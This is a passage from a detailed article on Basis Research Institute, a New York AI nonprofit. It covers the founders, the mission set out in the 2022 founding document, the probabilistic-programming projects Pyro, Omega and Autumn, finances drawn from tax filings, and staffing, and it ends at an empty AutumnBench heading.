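# Basis Research Institute: its founding, mission and history

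## Who founded Basis and what they had built before

Basis Research Institute, usually called Basis, is a nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory in New York. Zenna Tavares, Eli Bingham and Emily Mackevicius founded it around 2022. Its website gives two goals: to find the mathematical principles of reasoning and learning and turn them into software, and to help society with problems that nobody can solve today. A Basis job advert, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning / AI*, also mentions an office in Cambridge. The institute has no connection with the New York accounting software company also called Basis.

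The best evidence for when Basis was founded is in its tax returns. *Basis Research Institute*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, starts with the fiscal year that ended in June 2022. Basis closed that year with net assets of $2,946,718, exactly the year's income minus its spending, so it carried nothing over from an earlier year. It seems to have opened during that fiscal year, and probably late in it, since it spent only about $53,000.

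Business directories give different founding dates for Basis. Built In's *Basis Research Institute* lists 2022, while Startups.fm's *Basis Research* lists 2020, which is too early unless Basis existed for more than a year without any money. Filed.dev's *Basis Research Institute* lists 1 December 2022, five months after the first fiscal year closed. Filed.dev identifies the institute by its tax number, so its date may be that of a step in the tax registration.

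### The founders and the people around them

Tavares studies how people get from observation to knowledge, and builds programming languages and statistical tools that do some of this work. According to the career summary on Tavares's website, quoted by the Chinese writer 范阳 (2025) in *Basis*, Tavares completed a doctorate in cognitive science and statistics at MIT, then held a postdoctoral post in MIT's computer science laboratory under Armando Solar-Lezama, with a tie to Joshua Tenenbaum's cognitive science group. Columbia University then made Tavares its first Alan Kanzer Innovation Scholar. In a directory entry for AI Institutes, Tavares mentions liking to design "little programming languages".

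Bingham was a senior research scientist at Uber AI Labs, where he helped create the programming language Pyro. He then became a machine learning fellow at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre that belongs to MIT and Harvard.

Mackevicius, the experimentalist, studied how birds learn to sing for her doctorate at MIT. An older version of Basis's staff page lists her as a member of the Simons Society of Fellows and a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, recording from the brains of birds that hide food and remember where. At Basis she leads a group on collaborative intelligence and records groups of animals foraging in places as far apart as New York City and Arctic Alaska.

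All three worked part-time at Basis at first. Intellispect's *Basis Research Institute*, an extract from the early tax returns, lists Tavares as president at 16 hours a week and the other two as directors at 8 hours each. Solar-Lezama has also been an unpaid director since the first filing. He leads the Computer-Aided Programming Group at MIT. He supervised Tavares and also wrote papers with him on both of the MIT projects described below.

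Tenenbaum and Kevin Ellis are advisers to Basis. Ellis is a computer scientist at Cornell who, like Solar-Lezama, works on getting computers to write programs. The other two advisers are Anthony Philippakis, who was chief data officer at the Broad, where Bingham has his fellowship, and Rui Costa, who ran the Zuckerman Institute, where both Tavares and Mackevicius worked. Nearly everyone in this small group had ties to MIT, Columbia or the Broad. There is no record of how the three founders came to start Basis together.

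### Rain, a sprinkler and three techniques

In their founding document, which they wrote in 2022 and Basis published in May 2025, the founders describe a cycle in which they would identify a general principle of reasoning, build it into software, try the software on a practical problem that existing tools can't handle, put what they learn back into the software, and repeat. In the text that 范阳 reposted, they offer two earlier systems, Pyro and Omega, as proof that the method works. Both are probabilistic programming languages.

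Suppose that on any given day it rains with probability 0.3. A sprinkler runs with probability 0.5, whatever the weather, and either one wets the grass. As a program:

```
rain      = flip(0.3)
sprinkler = flip(0.5)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
```

Each run produces one possible day. Probabilistic programming means writing a model of an uncertain situation as a program like this one and using general-purpose software to work out what the evidence implies. Suppose you see wet grass and want to know the probability that it rained. The grass stays dry only when there is neither rain nor sprinkler, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the grass is wet with probability 0.65. Every rainy day is a wet day, so the probability of rain, given wet grass, is 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. The crudest way to estimate this by computer is to run the program thousands of times, discard the runs with dry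 grass, and find the fraction of the remaining runs in which it rained. Practical systems use much more sophisticated methods to find the same probability.

If you wet the grass yourself with a hose, it is just as wet as before, but the probability of rain stays at 0.3 because hosing a lawn doesn't change the weather. This is causal reasoning, which means working out what would happen if you changed something, rather than which things tend to occur together. In the program, it means replacing the third line with `wet = true` and leaving the first two alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this kind of replacement "do".

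To answer a counterfactual question, you need both steps, starting with the evidence. Suppose the grass is wet and you want to know whether it would still have been wet with the sprinkler off. You first use the evidence, which raises the probability of rain to 0.46, and then switch off the sprinkler. Without it, the grass is wet exactly when it rained, so the answer is 0.46. If you knew nothing about the day, switching off the sprinkler would give 0.3.

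Program synthesis works in the opposite direction, with a computer searching for a program that explains a set of examples or meets a specification. From a daily record of rain, sprinkler use and wet grass, it has to find the rule `wet = rain or sprinkler`. The simpler rule `wet = rain` fails on any day when the sprinkler runs without rain. If the record has no day with both rain and sprinkler, "one or the other but not both" fits equally well, and the data can't show which rule is right. If nobody recorded the sprinkler, no rule about rain alone will fit, and the computer has to add a hidden cause.

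### Pyro

Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) begin *Pyro* with the complaint that researchers were still building most elaborate probabilistic models from scratch, as one-off systems. The existing languages meant to spare them this work traded flexibility against scale. Church, an early one, could express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate, but it could not handle large datasets. Edward, a later one, could handle them, but only for models whose structure stayed fixed from one run to the next.

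Pyro was an attempt to get both. It uses Python, the most common language in AI research, and is built on PyTorch, a standard library for deep learning. It adds only two basic commands to Python, one for making a random choice and one for registering a number that the software can adjust. Everything else, including loops and branches, is ordinary Python, so the random choices made during a run can determine which other random quantities the model contains.

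To draw conclusions from data, the user typically writes a second program, called a guide, which is an adjustable guess at the answer. Pyro then adjusts the guide's numbers, one small batch of data at a time, to bring the guess closer to the true answer. In the wet grass example, the guide could flip one coin for rain and another for the sprinkler, with the second coin's bias depending on how the first landed. The rain coin's bias could start anywhere and should end up near 0.46. A separate component, Poutine, handles the bookkeeping, so researchers can change the method of inference without rewriting the model.

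The team tested Pyro on two known models. The first was trained on images of handwritten digits, and they timed each training step in Pyro and in plain PyTorch. With a small network, Pyro took 6.79 milliseconds and PyTorch 3.82, a difference of about 78%. With a network five times as wide, Pyro took only about 33% longer, because more of the time went on arithmetic that both versions share. The second model learned from digitised chorales. Pyro matched the published score (−6.87 against −6.93, where higher is better), and a few extra lines of code raised it to −6.80.

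These results are good for a tool but weaker evidence for the founders' whole method, because neither test was a practical problem that existing software couldn't handle. Pyro does provide evidence for the first half of the loop, turning general principles into software that other people can build on. Several of the Pyro team also helped write a library of probability distributions for PyTorch, which lacked a good one. The founders say Pyro is widely used in universities and industry, and Basis credits Bingham with software that reaches "many thousands of users" but gives no count. Three of the ten people who wrote the 2018 paper (Bingham, Martin Jankowiak and Fritz Obermeyer) later worked at Basis.

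### Omega

The earlier form of Omega, developed at MIT, dealt with uncertainty rather than causes. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (Tavares, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addressed a gap in existing languages, which could treat rainfall as uncertain but computed *expected* rainfall as a single fixed number. Expected rainfall goes up when you see clouds, so in a sense it is uncertain too. Omega let a programmer treat averages and probabilities as things that vary with the evidence, and impose conditions on them. To make a hiring model fairer, for example, a programmer could require that it offer jobs to two groups at similar rates, and the software would infer a model that met the requirement. Previously, a programmer could only check a finished model against it.

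The founding document refers to the later version. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, added Pearl's "do" as an operation that works on any program. In their example, an expert witness has one frame of video and must say whether a driver was to blame for a crash. She writes a simulation of the car, the driver, the pedestrian and the camera, conditions it on the frame to infer the car's speed, and then asks whether the crash would still have happened at the speed limit. She can ask about another possible cause, such as the obstacle that hid the pedestrian, by adding one line of code.

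In a simpler example from the same paper, a player picks 1, the computer draws a whole number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the draw is within one of the pick. If the player loses, the draw must have been 3, 4, 5 or 6. Picking 4 would have won on three of those draws, so the probability that it would have won is 3/4. In a new game, the probability is only 3/7, because there is no loss to rule out 0, 1 and 2.

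Counterfactuals are hard to implement because most languages compute a variable's value as soon as they reach its definition, and keep only the value. If a program sets x to 0 and then sets y equal to x, the language stores y as 0 and can't work out what y would have been had x been 1. Omega stores the definitions and computes values only on demand, so it can change x and recompute y. Tavares and colleagues also proved that "do" is a real addition to the language, in the sense that no local rewriting rule could produce it from the features the language already had.

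In August 2021, Koppel, Solar-Lezama and colleagues presented this mechanism at a programming-languages workshop, in *Dynamic Scope + Laziness = Counterfactuals*. The talk just before theirs was on a paper by Bingham, Obermeyer and two others. Basis had probably not opened yet, and it is unknown whether Tavares and Bingham were already planning it.

People outside the team were more measured about Omega than the founders were. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a survey of scientific computing methods, credits it with "initial steps" towards reading programs causally. That seems about right, since Tavares and colleagues limited Omega to answering what-if questions about a model that somebody has already written, without finding the model itself.

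### Autumn

Another MIT project dealt with finding the model. Autumn is a small programming language for simple video games on a grid, and AutumnSynth is an algorithm that tries to recover such a game's source code from observations of someone playing it. *Synthesis of Reactive Programs with Structured Latent State*, a workshop paper, introduced AutumnSynth in 2021, before Basis first published an account of the project. Solar-Lezama, Tenenbaum and Tavares supervised Das's 2022 master's thesis on the algorithm, *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Learn Causal Reactive Programs*. All four then co-wrote the full paper, *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (2023), with other colleagues.

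Basis' *Autumn* (2023) explains the method's two stages with a game in the style of Mario. AutumnSynth first picks out the objects in each frame and tracks them over time. It then looks for a visible cause of every change. For example, Mario moves left when the player presses the left arrow, and a coin vanishes when Mario lands on it. Some changes have no visible cause. Mario can shoot only if he has collected a coin, but the screen doesn't show how many he has, so the same key press sometimes fires a bullet and sometimes does nothing. When the first stage can't find a visible cause, the second adds a hidden variable, here the number of coins, and works out which events raise or lower it.

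AutumnSynth recovered 27 of the 30 programs in one test suite, with a limit of 24 hours. It also recovered 21 of the 27 in a second suite of Atari-style games, which nobody had written in the Autumn language. The second result is more convincing because the language's designers could not have shaped those games to suit it. Still, these are small, simple worlds with clean data, and a human player, not AutumnSynth, chooses every move. A scientist or a child would press a key to see what it does, and Basis named that kind of active learning as one of the next steps. Ria Das, who wrote the thesis, later joined the institute as a research scientist.

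## The 2022 founding document: its mission and its case for a nonprofit

The founding document is part research programme and part business plan. 范阳 reposted a version that pairs a Chinese translation with much of the original English. In that version, the founders give Basis two goals. The first is to build a "universal reasoning engine", general software that would let a group of any size apply everything people know to any problem or decision. The second is to make society better at solving "intractable problems", including current ones but, more importantly to the founders, future ones.

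The engine is based on a theory called computational rationality. According to this theory, a good reasoner writes down what it knows in a formal way, draws conclusions by approximating the laws of probability, and treats its own computing time as a scarce resource. In the wet grass example, the probability of rain is 0.46. An estimate from 100 runs of the program will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.6. Whether the extra accuracy justifies a hundred times as much computing depends on the question. If you only want to know which is more likely, that it rained or that the sprinkler was on, 100 runs are nearly always enough, because the sprinkler's probability is much higher, at 0.77.

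The founders want to add causal reasoning to this theory. Their central technical bet is that people can write every kind of knowledge as programs, and that reasoning consists of transforming those programs. A very small example is replacing a line with `wet = true` to find out what hosing the lawn would do. Neural networks would supply fast approximate answers where exact ones would take too long. The engine would also have to handle logic, optimisation and decision-making in the same framework. The founders call this "a seemingly insurmountable technical challenge", partly because each field has its own jargon and hand-made tricks.

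### From problems to software and back

The two goals depend on each other because work on each practical problem improves the software for the next, a cycle the founders credit for Pyro and Omega. The founders cite relational databases, optimising compilers and microprocessor design as fields where researchers built up general knowledge this way. A shop and a hospital keep very different records, but both can search them with the same database software, so an improvement made for one helps the other.

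Basis planned three layers of software. An application solves one problem, and the outside partners who helped build it would ideally maintain it. A module holds a technique that several problems share, and the infrastructure lets modules work together. Whenever a team wrote something general for an application, Basis would extract it into a module. It would almost never write a module before a problem required one. On Heavybit's *Ep. #28, Collective Intelligence with Emily Mackevicius*, Mackevicius described a similar arrangement, with "core tech" connecting basic science to tools for local policymakers.

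The founders chose this indirect route because they thought their theory was too broad to attack head-on. It makes the choice of problems very important, since a badly chosen one would leave the engine no better than before. A challenge problem has to require new ways of organising knowledge and people through software, and it has to push reasoning technology forward in a way that helps elsewhere. Basis would develop proposals with outside partners, without an open call, and judge them on five criteria:

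- Theoretical impact: does the problem need new methods that would advance the research programme and help with other challenges?
- Project impact: does the problem matter in itself, and is there a clear mechanism by which better technology would help to solve it?
- Team fit: can Basis and its partners do the work, does the project really need Basis, and does each side have someone in charge?
- Risk: would the project make Basis's whole portfolio too risky or too safe, and does it depend on a single breakthrough?
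- Growth potential: can the project start small and later make good use of more money, data, people or computing power?

The founders emphasize theoretical impact, which they think many AI labs neglect because those labs treat applied work as a product or a showcase.

One of Basis' own challenges is about cells. Biologists would like to watch a healthy cell become cancerous, but *Our work* explains that their most powerful instruments usually destroy the sample, so they can't measure the same cell twice. Basis proposed to combine what is known about how cells change with reference data and experiments in a model that could partly infer what a second measurement would have found. What it would have found is a counterfactual question, like whether the grass would still have been wet with the sprinkler off, so a good method for answering it should be useful outside biology. The project does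 well on both kinds of impact. Its risk is harder to judge, because nobody can take the second measurement to check the model's answer directly.

### Why a new institution, and why a nonprofit?

The founders argue that nobody yet knows how to build reasoning technology general enough for the full range of practical problems. Solving one problem doesn't necessarily help with the next, so somebody has to extract the general lesson and put it into software that others can reuse. In the founders' view, researchers at companies and universities often lack the time, money or incentive to turn their results into reusable open-source software. When these researchers take on applied problems, they often do so to demonstrate a method or meet a business need, and the work rarely drives basic research. The founders conclude that building the technology they want requires a new kind of environment as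 well as new ideas.

Pyro and Omega are awkward examples for this argument, since Pyro came out of Uber and Omega out of MIT. The founders reply that both systems are incomplete, largely because of the conditions in which they were built. That is plausible, but the founders don't name any feature that Uber or MIT kept them from adding.

Even if every step is right, the argument supports only an independent laboratory with patient funding. A company with a patient owner could provide that, and so could a university institute that employed its own engineers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, makes a related argument that the people who design research should control the money, so that they can act on what they find instead of following the plan in their grant proposal. This too is an argument for autonomy, which doesn't require a particular legal form. The Federation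 adds that many of the new research organisations outside universities are too young to have clear results.

The case for open source doesn't settle whether Basis should be a nonprofit either, because companies can also publish code, as Uber did with Pyro. The founders do give good reasons for publishing it. They expect open code to reach more people, including some who will extend it in ways Basis could not have imagined. They also expect it to simplify the legal side of working with partners and to bring more concrete feedback than academic papers do.

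The founders want to spread their technology for "broad social benefit", which means giving away their main product. A company's investors might accept this for a few years and then want to close the code or steer research towards whatever sells. Basis has no shareholders who could make such demands, because it is a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US tax-exempt organisation without owners. This is the best argument for a nonprofit, though the founders only hint at it. Donations are also tax-deductible, which helps an organisation that depends on outside funding. The founders announce this legal status in their opening summary but don't explain why they chose it.

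Parts of the founding document read like a plan for a company. It describes a "structurally underserved market" of experts with hard problems, AI researchers outside Basis, and open-source developers. Basis expects success with these groups to give it a lasting competitive advantage. But the document calls these people collaborators, not customers, and Basis would rather work closely with a few of them than serve as many as possible from a distance. The experts would get new methods and more computing power than most academic labs can afford, while the researchers would get well-maintained software to build on. If companies underserve this market, the reason may be that it isn't very profitable, which would be another argument for a charity.

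Mackevicius has given a more personal reason for starting Basis. She told Heavybit that she was considering applying for tenure-track faculty jobs when she realised that she loved some things about academic life and wished others were different. Starting Basis gave her a chance to define, with her co-founders, the kind of place she wanted to work in. When the interviewer joked that neither academia nor nonprofits pay well, she replied that she had known she wanted to do research and be surrounded by interesting ideas. Her account doesn't explain why Basis became a nonprofit rather than a company.

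Tavares and Ellis gave a long interview to the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in April 2025. VoiceRank's summary covers abstraction, learning through active exploration and their plans for new benchmarks, but not Basis's legal form.

### The planned organisation

The founders' plan for staff follows more directly from their complaints about universities. Most employees would be researchers and engineers on long contracts, with competitive salaries that didn't depend on any particular grant. Basis would pool its money and spend it wherever it was useful, unless a donor had earmarked it for a specific project. The directors would raise the money and make the final decisions on hiring, firing and finance. As far as possible, they would keep funding arrangements away from day-to-day work and major technical decisions.

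Staff would work on temporary projects, each under a technical lead, rather than in fixed research groups with permanent, full-time managers. Any employee could propose a project, and a small panel chosen for that proposal would recommend whether to accept it. Basis would accept a project only if it could guarantee enough money and people, so that projects could "succeed or fail on their own merits". Researchers would gain responsibility as their projects grew, without the usual worries about grants, publications and paperwork.

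Parts of this plan appear on Basis's 2026 careers page, where Basis still promises employees autonomy and responsibilities that grow with their projects. The page lists an opening for a writer of scientific proposals, which fits the aim of sparing researchers some fundraising work. It also lists one for a manager to coordinate research and engineering across several projects, a role the founders did not describe. Basis also offers postdoctoral fellowships, including one in "a research area defined by you", a more traditional academic arrangement that departs from the idea of letting challenge problems set the research agenda.

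The founders said the plan would work only if Basis delivered on its promises and money for AI research stayed plentiful compared with the supply of good researchers and engineers. They thought the second condition was quite likely to hold for "at least" the next three to five years, or until 2025 to 2027. Basis can't honestly offer long contracts unless it expects new money to arrive before the old money runs out. Pooling also depends on donors who are willing to give without earmarking. A shortage of talent also has a drawback for a nonprofit, because it pushes up the salaries that Basis has to match.

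### Machine learning since 2022

The founders rest their scientific case for Basis on the claim that even the best machine learning systems fall far short of human breadth and flexibility, and tend to struggle with cause and effect, with uncertainty and with telling fact from fiction. In *Understanding and Mechanizing Human Reasoning*, a 2022 profile from Columbia University's Data Science Institute, Tavares contrasts most machine learning, which finds patterns in huge datasets, with his own approach, which starts from a model of how things affect one another. With such a model, he can infer from infection rates how easily a disease spreads, and then ask whether a different public policy would have kept the rates lower.

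The claim about breadth is much weaker now than it was in 2022. By late 2026, general-purpose models could write large pieces of software, design proteins, and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Their causal reasoning is harder to assess, since pure mathematics doesn't involve causes. But these models also do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, including running experiments. An experiment involves changing something to see what happens, which is hard to do well without some understanding of cause and effect. The founders were describing the systems of their day and did not predict that the weaknesses would last. Still, as this premise weakens, Basis increasingly needs another reason for its approach.

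Basis gave a talk, *Basis — A Programming Languages Take on Principled Foundations for AI*, in January 2026 at Languages for Inference, a workshop in Rennes that it also sponsored. In the abstract, Basis concedes that machine learning is powerful and is changing fields "from mathematics to robotics", but objects that its techniques are "often ad-hoc, opaque and hard to analyse". It proposes to build on program synthesis, probabilistic programming and algebraic effects. With algebraic effects, a program calls an operation, such as a random choice, and separate code determines how to carry it out. Pyro already works this way.

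This is a stronger argument than the claim about breadth, because it doesn't depend on machine learning failing. A neural network might also give the probability of rain as 0.46. But anyone who doubts the wet grass program's answer can read its three lines, see that it assumes the sprinkler's use doesn't depend on the weather, and change that assumption. The founding document already makes part of this point when it calls for machines that can explain how and why they reach their conclusions. But the argument here supports the narrower aim of building systems that people can understand and check, whether or not other systems can solve the same problems. Basis would still have to show that readable models can handle large, messy problems, or people will use opaque systems that can.

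Work by Basis's adviser Ellis suggests combining the two approaches. In the abstract of a talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ellis reports that neither symbolic programs nor purely neural methods are strictly better at inferring general rules from examples. VoiceRank's summary describes the same pattern on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles. Some puzzles were easier for a system that searched for an explicit program and others for a neural network that predicted the answer directly, but a combination did better than either alone.

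Ellis also found that large language models could not explain human reasoning without extra probabilistic machinery, which favors Basis's approach. But knowledge written in ordinary language explained human learning better than knowledge written in a specially designed formal language. This result fits less well with the Basis founders' interest in designing such languages.

### Changes to the text and to the mission

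The founding document that Basis published in 2025 probably differs somewhat from the one its founders wrote in 2022. It describes five challenge problems, including a robot-design project in which large language models operate engineering software. An earlier version of Basis's website describes the other four in nearly the same words but doesn't mention robots. Basis's introduction dates the document to 2022 and doesn't mention any revisions. Other passages do look early, such as the founders' statement that they can't settle the technical details of the software platform until Basis is up and running. Most likely, somebody updated the list of examples and left much of the rest alone, though there may be other changes that are harder to spot.

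The main ideas, at least, including the founders' complaint about the state of AI, date from 2022 and were not added in 2025. In *Blueprints for a Universal Reasoning Machine*, a talk that year at the programming conference Strange Loop, Tavares promised to sketch both the machine and the kind of organisation needed to build it. He also helped organise a July workshop on "universal reasoning systems" at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop's abstract, *Beyond Bayes*, says that recent advances had exposed gaps in researchers' understanding of reasoning, and that automated reasoning tools were still inflexible and hard to combine.

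Basis had changed its mission statement by the time it published the document. Basis' *Our Mission*, from 2026, gives the first goal as to "understand and build intelligence" and no longer mentions the universal reasoning engine. The older version of the page, from when Mackevicius was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia, already has this wording. So does the podcast page for Knowledge Distillation's *Neuroscience and AI with Basis co-founder Emily Mackevicius*, which dates from April 2024 or later. The second goal, to help society solve intractable problems, has stayed the same.

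The explanation of the first goal has changed less than its headline, but it no longer includes the requirement that the principles of reasoning be independent of any specific problem, and "a new generation of AI software" has become "software". Understanding now comes before building, which suits an institute that also studies birds and rats. Tavares describes his own work in a similar order on his personal website, where his first goal is to understand how humans reason and his second is to build tools for science and engineering.

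The new wording is more modest, and it makes success harder to judge. Researchers can test whether a universal reasoning engine handles a new kind of problem, but almost any good research on minds or machines helps to "understand and build intelligence".

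## Money, staff and phases of growth since 2022

The founders wanted to pool their money and offer staff long contracts, but the institute's income has varied too much from year to year to make that easy. The figures in this table come from the tax returns on ProPublica. The last column is net assets divided by the year's expenses, which shows how long the reserves would have lasted at that rate of spending with no new income.

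| Fiscal year (to June) | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets | Reserves would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.00m | $0.05m | +$2.95m | $2.95m | 55 years |
| 2023 | $1.37m | $1.01m | +$0.36m | $3.31m | 39 months |
| 2024 | $0.51m | $1.50m | −$0.99m | $2.32m | 19 months |
| 2025 | $4.75m | $2.95m | +$1.80m | $4.12m | 17 months |

The 55-year figure is meaningless because Basis had hardly begun to spend, but the later figures are more useful. Basis had more money in June 2025 than ever before, but it would have lasted only seventeen months, less time than the smaller sum it held in June 2023, because spending had nearly tripled. That is a short time for an institute that wants to offer long contracts.

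### Fiscal 2022: a start on donations

All of the first year's revenue, $2,999,975, came from contributions. That is $25 short of $3 million, so it may have been a single gift minus a bank fee, or several gifts. No public document names the donor or donors. US charities must report their large donors to the IRS, but the public copies of their returns leave out the names.

Basis spent $53,257 that year, about a third of it on wages. The same return lists $107,123 in pay for Tavares, Mackevicius and Martin Jankowiak, a research scientist. That is about twice the year's total spending, so the pay figures must cover a different period from the accounts.

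### Fiscal 2023: first hires and a DARPA subcontract

In its second year, Basis spent $1.01 million, 72% of it on wages. It received exactly $1,000,000 in private gifts, again from donors it hasn't named, and $366,563 that ProPublica classifies as "other revenue".

According to the return, which Intellispect excerpts, Basis was a subrecipient in a contract with DARPA, the US military's research agency. As a subrecipient, Basis received part of the work and money from another organisation that held the contract. Basis also reported working towards its first "core technology release", probably ChiRho, which it describes as an experimental language for causal reasoning.

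The DARPA programme, which Basis doesn't name in the return, was almost certainly Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM). DARPA (2022) announced the ASKEM teams that September and listed Basis alongside Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin. The programme aimed to help scientists keep their models up to date and adapt them quickly, especially models of epidemics and space weather. Some teams would extract models from papers and computer code, and others would compare and combine them. Basis's team would build tools for running simulations, for fitting them to data and for causal inference. This work resembles the infection-rate example that Tavares gave Columbia that year.

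Neither DARPA nor Basis has published Basis's share of the money. The $366,563 is a good candidate, because a subcontract is payment for work, not a gift. Other organisations also owed Basis $84,264 at the end of the year, which is consistent with billing for work already done. ASKEM was due to last 42 months, in two equal phases. If it began around the time of the announcement and Basis stayed for both phases, this income stopped around March 2026.

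### Fiscal 2024: the deficit

Revenue then fell by almost two-thirds because Basis received no gift on the scale of the previous two years. The early donations had left it enough money to keep hiring, and spending rose by almost half. Basis ran a deficit of $989,082 and covered about two-thirds of the year's spending from its reserves.

The donations that are easiest to trace come from this period and just after it. They involve the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, many of them to organisations working on AI safety. Each adviser estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software divides the money using these estimates. The fund says it designed the system to favour applicants that at least one adviser is keen to support, so a grant doesn't mean every adviser was keen.

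The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) includes $126,000 for Basis. The donors in that round were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists another $296,000 from Tallinn. Both grants were unrestricted general support, which the founders' plan depended on.

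All of the $296,000 came from a panel of three advisers called the Fairness Track. The fund's other two panels recommended nothing for Basis, but they may not have considered it. Only applicants with an advance grant were sure to qualify for all three panels, and Basis did not have one.

Impala's *Basis Research Institute*, a page in a charity directory, lists two 2024 grants from a different charity, Founders Pledge, and doesn't mention Tallinn. The grants total $422,000, and the larger is just over $296,000. These are almost certainly the same two grants, since $126,000 and $296,000 add up to exactly $422,000. ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* shows that Founders Pledge operates a donor-advised fund, which could explain the different names. Donors to such a fund take the tax deduction when they give and later recommend where the money should go. Founders Pledge probably passed on Tallinn's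 money, although the $126,000 could have come from the Future of Life Institute.

If the $126,000 arrived before July 2024, about $360,000 of that year's "other revenue" remains unexplained. That is close to the previous year's $366,563, which would be consistent with a DARPA subcontract paying a steady amount, though this is a guess based on two numbers.

### Fiscal 2025: spending nearly doubles

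Revenue rose ninefold in fiscal 2025, to $4.75 million. ProPublica classes $4,721,587 of it as "other" and none as contributions. This doesn't show that Basis had replaced donations with earned income, because at least one gift seems to be included under "other". The Survival and Flourishing Fund held its 2024 round in the second half of the year, and Impala dates the larger Founders Pledge grant to 2024, so the $296,000 must have arrived between July and December 2024, which falls in fiscal 2025.

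ProPublica's "other" revenue category looks more like a remainder than a type of income. Intellispect's itemised version of the fiscal 2023 return shows total revenue of $1,374,383, but gifts and investment income add up to $1,007,820 and every other line is zero. The difference is $366,563, exactly the amount ProPublica lists as "other".

This leaves about $4.4 million from unknown sources. It may include DARPA money, ordinary gifts, and grants for particular projects, such as those from the British research agency ARIA and the charity Wild Animal Initiative. According to Impala's summary, Basis relies on one funder for over half its revenue, which would mean at least $2.4 million from a single source in fiscal 2025. However, ChatGPT wrote that summary, and the only funder listed on the page is Founders Pledge, whose grants were far smaller than that.

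It is also unclear whether Tallinn's funding will continue. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's full list of grants includes none to Basis in 2025 or 2026, though Basis may not have applied. The fund suggested in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) that other donors give Basis another $170,000 to $350,000. There is no record of whether anyone did.

Most of the new spending went on staff. Basis paid $2,215,717 in salaries in fiscal 2025, or 75% of its expenses, excluding payroll taxes and benefits. It also gave $60,000 to Harvard College, its only grant to another organisation listed in Grantable, a database of grantmakers. The grant's purpose is unknown, but Basis shares a postdoctoral fellow with a Harvard laboratory.

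The three founders started at 8 to 16 hours a week, and all were working 40 by the fiscal 2025 return. Bingham, who had taken no pay in any earlier return, received $130,825 that year. Tavares received $195,200, only about $7,500 more than Rafal Urbaniak, the best-paid research scientist. Three other scientists earned between $172,000 and $184,000. In fiscal 2024, the scientist Sam Witty had earned $205,713, nearly three times as much as Tavares. The founders had promised competitive salaries, and they seem to have paid them to their scientists.

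### Who works there

An older stored copy of Basis's team page lists 13 people and a later one lists 30, but both totals include students and visitors as well as staff.

| | Older page | Later page |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 3 | 3 |
| Research scientists and engineers | 4 | 10 |
| Part-time research scientists | 2 | 3 |
| Postdoctoral fellows | 0 | 2 |
| Interns, trainees and visitors | 2 | 7 |
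| Operations staff | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **13** | **30** |

Excluding interns, trainees and visitors, Basis grew from 11 people to 23. The number of researchers not listed as part-time, including the founders and postdoctoral fellows, rose from 7 to 15. One of the five operations staff is also part-time.

The later page dates from 2026, since it describes a trainee who will start a master's degree that autumn. The stored copy of the older page is from August 2025, but the text must be older because it leaves out Michelangelo Naim, Dmitry Batenkov and Jack Feser. Each earned more than $170,000 in the fiscal 2025 return, so they must have worked for most of a year, and the text probably dates from before the middle of 2024. The growth from 13 to 30 therefore took about two years or more, although the stored copies are only nine months apart.

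Two research scientists listed on the older page, Witty and Raj Agrawal, are not on the later one. Both worked on causal inference, which is central to the founders' plan, and Basis has not said why they left. Ria Das, who worked on Autumn, became part-time and is now a doctoral student at MIT. Jankowiak still works part-time as a scientist but is no longer listed as a director on the tax return.

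The earlier group consisted mostly of specialists in probability and causation. Newer staff have widened the range:

- Feser works on programming languages and on getting computers to write programs, particularly for databases.
- Kiran Gopinathan works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should.
- Tim Cooijmans and Cambridge Yang have worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.
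- Matt Levine combines equations for biological and physical systems with models learned from data.
- Naim used AI to model the brain before joining.
- Ralph Peterson, a postdoctoral fellow, studies groups of rats in New York City.

Feser's and Gopinathan's work fits the founders' bet on programs as a way to represent knowledge, while Peterson's fieldwork relates more to the newer aim to "understand and build intelligence".

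Business directories are not a reliable guide to the institute's headcount. Built In lists 7 employees, but that figure may be out of date, since Intellispect takes the same number from an early return. Startups.fm lists 11 to 50. Hirebase's *Basis Research Institute* lists 2 to 10, and wrongly credits the institute with an AI platform for accountants that belongs to an unrelated company.

### Offices and hiring

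Basis paid no rent in fiscal 2023. Its largest expense after wages was travel, at $72,808, which suggests a scattered team that met from time to time. By January 2025, Basis was advertising for a machine learning scientist to work in person in New York or Cambridge, Massachusetts, with some flexibility over hours. Another, stricter advert requires four days a week in the office. The public documents don't show when either office opened or what it cost.

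Basis was still hiring in 2026. Its careers page advertises for scientists in machine learning, programming languages and compilers, and robotics, a field that none of its full-time scientists lists as a speciality. Basis also offers summer internships and a fellowship shared with Ellis. In August 2026, Startup.jobs listed 18 open positions, though job boards often list the same job once for each office.

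No accounts yet show how Basis is paying for this. ProPublica's and Grantable's records end with fiscal 2025. The return for fiscal 2026, which ended in June 2026, was due in November, but charities can extend that deadline by six months, to May 2027.

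## Three projects compared with the mission

The founders wanted each Basis project to solve its own problem and produce general software that helps with the next one. AutumnBench tests how well people and AI systems learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. It has clearly produced reusable software, but it is a test of reasoning rather than the reasoning engine the founders wanted to build.

### AutumnBench

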